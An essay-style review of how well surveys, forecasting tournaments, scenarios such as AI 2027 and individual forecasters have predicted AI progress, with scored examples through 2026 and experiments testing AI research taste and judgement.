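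The later surveys also kept asking about things that AI could already do. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016, regardless of whether it thought AI could already do them, so that it could compare answers over time. Zhang and colleagues dropped the poker question because a program had beaten top professionals in July 2019. Levermore judged that AI could write simple Python programs by the time of the 2022 survey. Both tasks still appear in the 2023 chart of future milestones, on an axis marked from 2025 to 2035.

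The method would produce a future date even if most AI researchers followed the news. The fitted curves start on the day of the survey, so they can't show that something has already happened, and respondents who don't know about a result push the average later. The future date therefore doesn't show that researchers in general don't follow the news, though some may not. A few may also have read the question strictly, since winning the actual World Series of Poker means outlasting thousands of entrants, which the program did not do.

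Two of the tasks that AI Impacts added to its survey in 2023 were building a payment-processing website from scratch and adapting an open language model to a new purpose without help. Respondents gave even odds that AI would be able to do each by 2028. By 2026, agents had translated half a million lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days and repaired faults in small language models, so both tasks were also very probably feasible two years ahead of the forecast.

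More than 1,000 researchers answered the newest round, in December 2024, according to Todd. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's computer-checked solution to one of them appeared 21 months after the survey. The forecast was about 28 years too late, an error in the same direction as the 2016 Putnam error and slightly larger. So the 2019 correction either was too small or did not carry over from competition problems, which have known answers, to unsolved problems.

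Differences between the researchers who respond and those who don't could bias all of these results. AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague about the topic. In 2023, about 15% of the people it contacted took part. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts argues that this response rate is normal for such a large survey, and that too few people have strong views about AI's dangers to move the medians. But it still advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates.

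### The same question in different words

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

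The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations was there from the start, in 2016. Respondents who gave years expected machines to be able to do all tasks in 40 years and all occupations in 90. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of this happening within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations, a thousandfold difference. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task 40 years out but the job of an AI researcher only 50 years out, which is impossible if that job consists of tasks.

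Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The two questions differ in a couple of ways that might matter. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answered the question about occupations after dating the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about what a surgeon does all day may make it harder to imagine a machine that does everything. If that is the explanation, people give later dates when they think about details, and the quick answer about "every task" may be less considered. We won't be able to tell which date is more accurate until much later.

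AI Impacts warns against mixing questions about tasks with questions about whole jobs in one list. Jobs get later dates than tasks, whatever the subject. Newspapers and charts often put the 2016 milestones on a single timeline, where proving publishable theorems (a task) comes before AI research (a job). This order doesn't show that the experts thought AI research harder than mathematics, though readers could take it that way.

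Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Half of the 2023 respondents gave years and half gave probabilities, as in 2016. The forecast date for all tasks was 17 years away among those who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. Such changes in wording can shift a forecast by ten to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND that language models largely drafted.

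The effect of wording is less regular for the narrow tasks. In 2016, the respondents who gave years put a 50% chance at exactly ten years for 15 tasks. If wording made no difference, those who gave probabilities would also have said 50% within ten years, but they gave a lower chance for seven of the tasks, the same chance for five and a higher one for three. For another task, laundry, one half of the respondents put the chance within ten years at 90% and the other half put it at 55%.

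Since the wording affects some tasks more than others, it can change their order. The respondents who gave years expected a good history essay (seven years) before accurate transcription of noisy speech (ten years). Those who gave probabilities thought transcription much more likely within ten years, by 65% to 25%, and transcription did come first. Repeating the count of 220 pairs with their answers shows that they were better at ordering in general:

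| Form of the answer in 2016 | Right order | Wrong order | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until even odds | 105 | 57 | 58 |
| Chance within ten years | 146 | 51 | 23 |

Leaving out ties, people who gave probabilities were right about 74% of pairs of tasks, against 65% for those who gave years. Each group had only about 22 people, so chance could account for some of the difference. The question format may also matter, because people asked for a number of years tend to say ten, while people asked for a probability have to decide whether one task is likelier than another.

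## Forecasting tournaments and yearly predictions that have been scored

A survey records what researchers think on the day they answer it. Tournament forecasters compete for accuracy, read one another's arguments and can revise their numbers. If the errors in the 2016 survey came mainly from hasty answers, tournament forecasts should be much more accurate.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as pandemics and AI or superforecasters, who had proved their accuracy in earlier tournaments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the institute released in September 2025, scores the 38 questions that had come due by then, out of 172. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right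 and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had put on four AI results:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
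| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But better language models produced all four results, so the four misses are not independent. Anyone who underrated those models was bound to miss every time.

The superforecasters who underestimated progress in AI also overestimated progress in clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were further off on both, at $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. General optimism about technology could explain much of the error of RAND's 1964 panels, which were too hopeful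 about both fusion and machine translation, but it can't explain the errors of 2022, which ran in opposite directions.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and energy, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on energy. Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate of these groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

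However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two rules that require no judgement, predicting no change and extending the recent trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule would have missed every AI result in the table, but it more than made up for this on questions about subjects such as nuclear weapons.

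### Seven per cent on Wednesday, fifty on Thursday

Competition mathematics had already surprised forecasters once. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had built the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the best score on MATH was 6.9% at the time, and forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

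Google's Minerva model set that record on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Because the best score moves in jumps, a single reading is a poor test of a forecast. But the forecasters also underestimated progress over the longer term. They had expected a score just above 50% in 2025, about three years later than Minerva reached it.

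Steinhardt considered whether these forecasters were just bad at the job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which made some forecasts look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Its members gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would pass 50% by 2026. Steinhardt had thought the contest's forecast for 2025 surprisingly high, and at least one person had told Steinhardt's group that its dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any machine.

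The contest covered three other benchmarks. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best model scored about 68%. Recognition of actions in short videos improved somewhat faster than forecast, while recognition of photographs subtly altered to fool the systems improved somewhat more slowly. Both tasks rely on tacit skill, for which nobody can write down the rules, so a general tendency to underrate such skill doesn't explain why the two errors ran in opposite directions.

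A year later the forecasts for MATH were much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a best score of 69.6%, slightly below the middle of the range Steinhardt had forecast the previous summer. The Metaculus crowd forecast was slightly more accurate. The tournament's superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that the score would pass 55% by 2024, because they had missed that Minerva had just reached 50%. At least one participant later cited Steinhardt's first post as a warning not to underestimate progress, and the group raised its forecast. Part of the original error was therefore that they didn't know about a published result, which is much easier to correct than a mistaken view of what machines find hard.

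### Two Millennium problems in fifteen months

In June 2025 the institute started asking a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, whose forecasts the institute collects along with those of superforecasters and the public. For one early question, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the original seven in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one.

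In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave it a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving it at least an even chance by then and another quarter giving it 10% or less. On a related Metaculus question, set by isinlor (2020), the crowd in late 2025 gave a 38% chance that the next of these problems to be solved would be solved by AI.

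Less than a year after the panel's survey closed on 15 September 2025, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November 2026. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Armstrong and colleagues had chosen this problem in 2014 as an example of a goal whose date nobody could predict.

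*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own account of the work. In that account, Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier version of the question and then moving to one that might let two ideas combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. That fits the panel's wording, which covered both substantial help from AI and a solution by AI alone.

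The panel's forecasts will nonetheless get odd scores, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. To count by the 2027 date, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. The answer for 2027 will therefore be "no", and people who thought the problems far beyond AI will get excellent Brier scores. The 2030 date is still open, but the Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, and the Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of computer code with no accompanying paper.

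The median expert's 10% for 2027 was probably a judgement about the mathematics, because anyone who applied the two-year wait strictly would have put 2027 close to zero. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, did apply it strictly and gave 2%, as explained in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Some experts mentioned the wait in their written reasons, so they may have been less doubtful about AI than the 20% suggests. Setting the wait aside, the experts had in effect given a 10% chance to something that happened within a year.

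The written reasons are more informative than the numbers. People who gave low forecasts wrote that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or entirely new kinds of AI system, and that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted teenager an afternoon while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many also pointed out that only one of the seven had been solved in 25 years. People who gave high forecasts often wrote that mathematics is verifiable and clearly structured. Verifiability is usually brought up after a machine has succeeded, but these forecasters cited it a year in advance, so their answers are some of the better evidence that it is useful for forecasting.

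The optimists also had a hint from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, and a different company produced a solution 20 months after the remark. Mayland, who gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's figure, called the remark the biggest influence on the forecast. Mayland also considered Moravec's paradox, a reminder that a problem can be extremely hard for people and still be within reach of a machine.

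The panel underestimated progress in software too. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader also commented below the article that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one.

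In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was an hour and a half. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR, which runs this test, published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Most of the growth the panel expected by December had happened by 8 May.

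### Forecasts that ran ahead of AI

Some people have expected too much, mainly of code. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the following year, and 421 replied. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so as a group they were far more bullish than most researchers. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results:

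| Benchmark | When forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; strong human solution = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

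The starting figures make the forecasters look slightly better than they were, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the record on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to about 72%, so people who answered late had less progress left to predict. Even so, the median forecast was nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks.

Forecasters had sensible reasons for overestimating scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that programming suits models trained to reason, that companies work hard to raise this score because they advertise it, and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI agrees with all three arguments and is puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%. On Cybench, by contrast, many forecasters underestimated progress because they did not extend the existing trend, or because they expected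 companies to keep quiet about a model that was good at hacking.

The survey's largest error was on revenue, not benchmarks. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by December 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the actual figure was about $6.4 billion. But even if they had started from the correct figure and expected revenue to triple, which was at the high end of the growth they had in mind, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public worry about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's biggest problem when about 0.6% did.

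AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 forecasters, despite overestimating nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the revenue forecast of about $17 billion, which was too low, as the worst miss. Cotra had overrated AI's test scores and underrated its usefulness, whereas the conventional view is that enthusiasts do the reverse.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also ran ahead of events on several measures. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the group that wrote it, estimates that its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was again slower than forecast. In the scenario, the best score rose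 from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025:

Predicted gain: 85 − 72 = 13 points
Actual gain: 74.5 − 72 = 2.5 points
Pace: 2.5 ÷ 13 ≈ 19%

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted.

The 65% depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% of what was predicted and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project averages over categories instead, so that computing power doesn't dominate, and gets the lower figure of 65%. The group also says that a graph it published with the scenario contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace that the group's model actually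 implied.

Most of the scenario's descriptions of the world fared better than its numbers, in its writers' own judgement. They expected AI agents to be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and coding agents to save people hours. But they admit that part of what they described was already true when they published it. The scenario gave the leading company a head start of three to nine months, and they now put the real gap at two months or less.

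### Ten tasks for 2026

Benchmark scores are awkward for testing ideas about tacit skill, since nobody knows what kind of skill separates 75% from 85%. In January 2026 Cotra named ten concrete tasks instead, in five pairs. Each pair had an easier task, to which Cotra gave about an 80% chance of AI doing it by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) Cotra went through the list on 13 August, with help from two AI models:

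| Kind of task | About 80% likely | By August | About 20% likely | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Mathematics done, writing doubtful |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a complex new card game | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent one | Not done |
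| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |

Several systems had scored full marks at the Olympiad in July, a year after every model failed its hardest problem. Cotra judged that progress was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. Overall, the milestones seemed to be arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected.

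The final score will turn mostly on the party and the four-minute film. Suppose that the three easier tasks marked as done stay that way, the mathematics paper counts, and none of the other harder tasks happens. Then Cotra's Brier score will be:

Party and film both succeed: (5 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 4 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.10
Party and film both fail: (3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 0.64 + 4 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.22

A forecaster whose 80% and 20% probabilities were exactly right would score 0.16 on average, so both results would be respectable. Ten tasks are too few to tell a slightly cautious forecaster from a well-calibrated one.

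Of the five kinds of task, Cotra found the birthday party puzzling, because AI seemed able to do every part of it (finding a date, writing the invitation, counting replies, ordering a cake) yet nobody had shown one doing the whole job. According to one of the two AI models, it had probably happened without anyone reporting it. It was clearer that AI had not planned an entire wedding. Cotra reasoned that such a service would make money and that news of the first wedding planned this way would have spread. Cotra thinks that poor reliability and poor judgement would show badly on a project of that size.

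A wedding planner's judgement is a familiar kind of tacit knowledge, but the planner also spends months dealing with dozens of people who answer late and change their minds, and has one chance to get the day right. Any of these may cause the delay, and the difficulty of codifying the planner's judgement is only one possibility. A novice can easily find a checklist for planning a wedding.

The task of writing a mathematics paper divides more cleanly into parts. AI met the part with an explicit test first and still struggles with the part that depends on a reader's judgement. In the summer of 2026 AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked. Cotra counted the task as achieved until several people objected that the systems could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. The Riemann proof supports their objection.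 Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". No software can test whether a mathematician would learn anything from an explanation, even though software can check every line of the proof.

### Extending a trend or starting from the brain

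Most of these forecasters worked by extending a trend, and Mayland's forecast for driverless taxis is a tidy example. The panel's question asked what share of American ride-hailing trips such cars would provide. At the end of 2024 it was 0.27%, and Mayland assumed that it would double every year:

End of 2027: 0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%
End of 2030: 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%

The median expert forecasts were 7.3% and 20%. Mayland attributes the difference to regulation and the work of expanding city by city. A single year without growth would halve the calculated figure for 2030.

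In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) thinks this method is reliable for things AI can already do a little, and misleading for things it can't do at all, where there is no trend to extend. Erdil's example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. The 2016 survey asked about Python programs and the Putnam, so people had thought of such abilities by then, but they had no trend to extend.

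Erdil's second target is *Prediction Machines*, an economics book from the 2010s whose authors took the systems of their day, which were good at predicting one quantity from others, as a model for all later AI. A third is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of what AI will add to American output in ten years:

Share of work affected: 20% exposed × 23% worth automating = 4.6%
Gain in output: 4.6% × 17.6% higher productivity ≈ 0.8%

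Acemoglu's own figure is 0.7%. Erdil says the arithmetic is fine if AI in 2034 does the same tasks it did in 2024, only more cheaply.

Erdil is less fair to Frey and Osborne. Erdil quotes them as saying that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules, and counts this as a failed extrapolation. But they had also argued that computers were becoming able to learn many unwritten rules from data. In the same passage, they go on to say that computers will do best where success is easy to measure and evaluate. That prediction has held up well, and is close to what Wei proposed twelve years later.

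For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil recommends reasoning from first principles, which here means starting from the human brain. By the argument of Erdil's earlier essay, developers already have enough computing power and data for most tasks and lack only a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil here estimates the chance of finding one by 2030. The field had used at most about 10³⁰ operations on the search so far, and all of evolution could not have used more than 10⁴⁵. If success is equally likely at each tenfold step in between, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, then:

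Chance of success: 3 steps ÷ 15 steps = 20%

Erdil halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, then says the true figure should be higher, because engineers can make up for a worse method with more computing power. The result is hardly more reliable than a guess, because nobody knows where the upper limit lies, and the same calculation would give 50% if 10³⁶ operations were enough.

The scored forecasts support Erdil's division of labour fairly well. In 2021 AI could barely do competition mathematics, and every group's forecast of its progress was far too low. By the end of 2024 it could do some of FrontierMath, especially after o3, and a crowd of newsletter readers forecast the next year's score to within a point. For the Millennium problems, the only trend was one solution in 25 years, and forecasters who relied on that rate gave low numbers. Erdil's reasoning about the brain had been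 right about the direction here, since it implied that scientific reasoning would be among the easier things to automate.

For tasks with a very short record, a forecaster can use other benchmarks as the reference class. One reader of Steinhardt's first post noted that scores on an earlier language test had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release, almost the same jump as on MATH. Steinhardt tried a different approach in 2022, listing the improvements that researchers were likely to make and estimating how much each would add to the score. Most of those improvements happened, but the list left out an important source of progress, the additional data that larger models would train on.

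### Questions with an answer key

A tournament needs questions that will have clear answers by a fixed date. A mathematics benchmark is ideal because it has an answer key. But developers can also train a system against an answer key, so the tasks that are easiest to write questions about are also the ones they can train AI on most. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges in a footnote to the August scores that Cotra picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which made them easier for AI than most tasks.

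This bias affects how to read the whole record. All four AI results from the 2022 tournament and all five benchmarks in the 2025 survey had agreed marking schemes. Even RE-Bench, which is meant to represent AI research, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, and Epoch AI contrasts it with real projects that involve millions of lines of code. Forecasters who underrate AI on tasks like these may still overrate it at planning weddings or calming an upset patient, where nobody may have written a question that would reveal the error.

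However, forecasts can be too high even for tasks with an answer key. Software tests settle every problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet both the newsletter readers and the *AI 2027* group overestimated scores on it. The bias also doesn't fully explain the low forecasts, because forecasters who were close on the benchmarks underestimated revenue by nearly half. Revenue makes a good question because it is easy to measure, but no AI system can practise earning $30 billion, which depends on millions of customers deciding that AI is useful for their own untidy work.

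The Forecasting Research Institute uses votes to settle some questions that have no objective answer. Its panel forecasts when more than half of its members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition is roughly a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance of that agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, expects it by 2050. To do well on this question, a panellist has to predict both what AI systems will be able to do and how quickly a few hundred colleagues will agree that they can do it.

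## Experiments on judgement and tacit skill

Tournaments mostly cover tasks with an answer key, so their record provides little evidence about work that people judge by taste or experience. Since 2025, several research groups have tested such work directly. Their results help check some current claims about what will stay hard for AI.

### A list from September 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, asked experts what AI still lacked to do most mental work. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, reports their answers as of September 2025. According to AISI's summary of the study, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, AI was weak at tasks that are hard to check, take people a long time or involve messy surroundings. It was also unreliable, slow to adapt and had little original insight. AISI mostly interviewed people who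 expect larger language models to be able to do such work eventually, so it may have missed barriers that only doubters would name.

This list is easier to test than Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks because the institute suggested signs of progress in advance. For long tasks, the sign was the length of software jobs that AI completes half the time, which was then doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate was about 12 hours by early March, though the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR's test contains few tasks that long.

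Reliability has improved more slowly than such records suggest. Errors matter more in long jobs because they accumulate. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake in any of them ruins it:

99% success per step: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of jobs succeed
99.9% success per step: 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% of jobs succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That was twice the share in March, but an employee who failed at half of such tasks would need a lot of supervision. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal figures like these with estimates based on METR's test. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the METR-based estimates of task length are 33 times the length seen inside OpenAI and 41 times the length seen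 inside Google. Part of this gap may come from the method, since Naam infers the METR figures from a general index of model ability. Still, it is plausible that AI can handle longer tasks in a test than in real work, which is messier.

AISI uses "adaptability" to mean learning on the job, as Piore's factory workers did with their new machine. A language model normally stops changing once its developers release it, and can then use new information only if it fits into the text it is given. AISI suggested watching for models that adjust their own weights. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of such work, describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited them itself. Its score on new mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Another system, ELITE, left the model unchanged and rewrote the software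 around it, which raised its score on a programming benchmark from 60% to 85.6%.

Both experiments used tasks with clear scores, which most jobs lack. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a trial closer to office work. In February 2026, a writer there asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a newsletter article based on supplied data, then gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model fixed some faults but introduced others, and the writer would rather have started again. The trial involved only one writer and a model that is now a year old, but it tested the kind of learning an employer would want.

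The list has aged worst on original insight, at least in mathematics, where AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests, one of which required models to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

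### Choosing experiments

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Taste is a good example of tacit skill because experienced scientists rely on it but can seldom explain it. Two 2026 tests of taste gave opposite results.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models design and interpret experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. Each of their eight tasks is a problem in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model, and works as follows:

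1. A model or a human expert, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words.
2. A second AI agent writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result.
3. The Researcher uses the result to plan the next experiment, and continues until the chip has run for 40 hours or 120 hours have passed.
4. Software scores the final product on data that the Researcher has not seen.

The second agent is the same for everyone, so programming skill makes no difference. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and took the best attempt on each task as the standard. A model therefore had to beat only the best of about three people on each task.

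A model's taste score is the amount of computing an expert needs divided by the amount the model needs to do equally well. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model needs 20, the model gets a 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, got 0.03.

The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The recent jump was therefore in how fast models reach a good result, so the three-month trend is a poor basis for forecasting the quality of their results.

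The experts were still better at checking whether a result was due to chance. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This is surprising if the skills hardest to automate are those nobody has written down, because statistics textbooks explain how to account for chance variation, while nobody has written down how to think of a good experiment.

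Models have also become better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, which is among the most tacit research skills. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that had already run. They compared the models with a simple forecast that repeats the previous score and with a perfect forecaster, which would still miss slightly because results vary by chance. The best models' error is about halfway between the two.

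An AI grader compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature and found no new components. About 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs also contained none. But the experts didn't invent anything in their submissions either. Of those, 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted the settings of a known method and 8% altered one. Combining published methods is probably the sensible strategy for someone with one chip and 40 hours, so the test can't show that people are more original than machines.

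### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a different part of research judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Guessing would give 50%. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time over 92 pairs, and the worst about 41%, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

Making a test like this is hard because the experts disagree. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals that an AI model had written. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the pair who had not taken part in the discussion:

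| Preferences included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs, where the scores also differed by at least two points out of five | 77% |

The figure in the first row is barely better than chance. The human score of 77% therefore applies only to pairs for which at least one researcher felt sure and saw a large difference. On an ordinary pair, one expert's opinion would have done almost nothing to predict another's, so a model could hardly have done much worse than people.

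Fable 5's score of 60% is uncertain too. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring 60% or more would have been roughly 40%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and extra time helped it by as much when it scored proposals one at a time, which is evidence against luck. No other model did so in both formats.

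Newer models haven't continued the improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November on models released since the earlier test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the others scored near it. On easily checked tasks, by contrast, later models nearly always score higher.

Some of the failures look easy to repair. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and judges were instructed not to dwell on how well it did so, but the models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs whose proposals answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. The order of the two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, which is a problem but doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks taste.

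### Measured results and expert opinion

The most important difference between the two tests is how they score answers. TasteVal runs the experiments and measures the results, so a model can win even if it disagrees with every expert. In TASTE, nobody carried out the proposed research, so nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the researchers instead measured agreement with people and looked for cases where people agree. A model with better judgement than the experts would therefore lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

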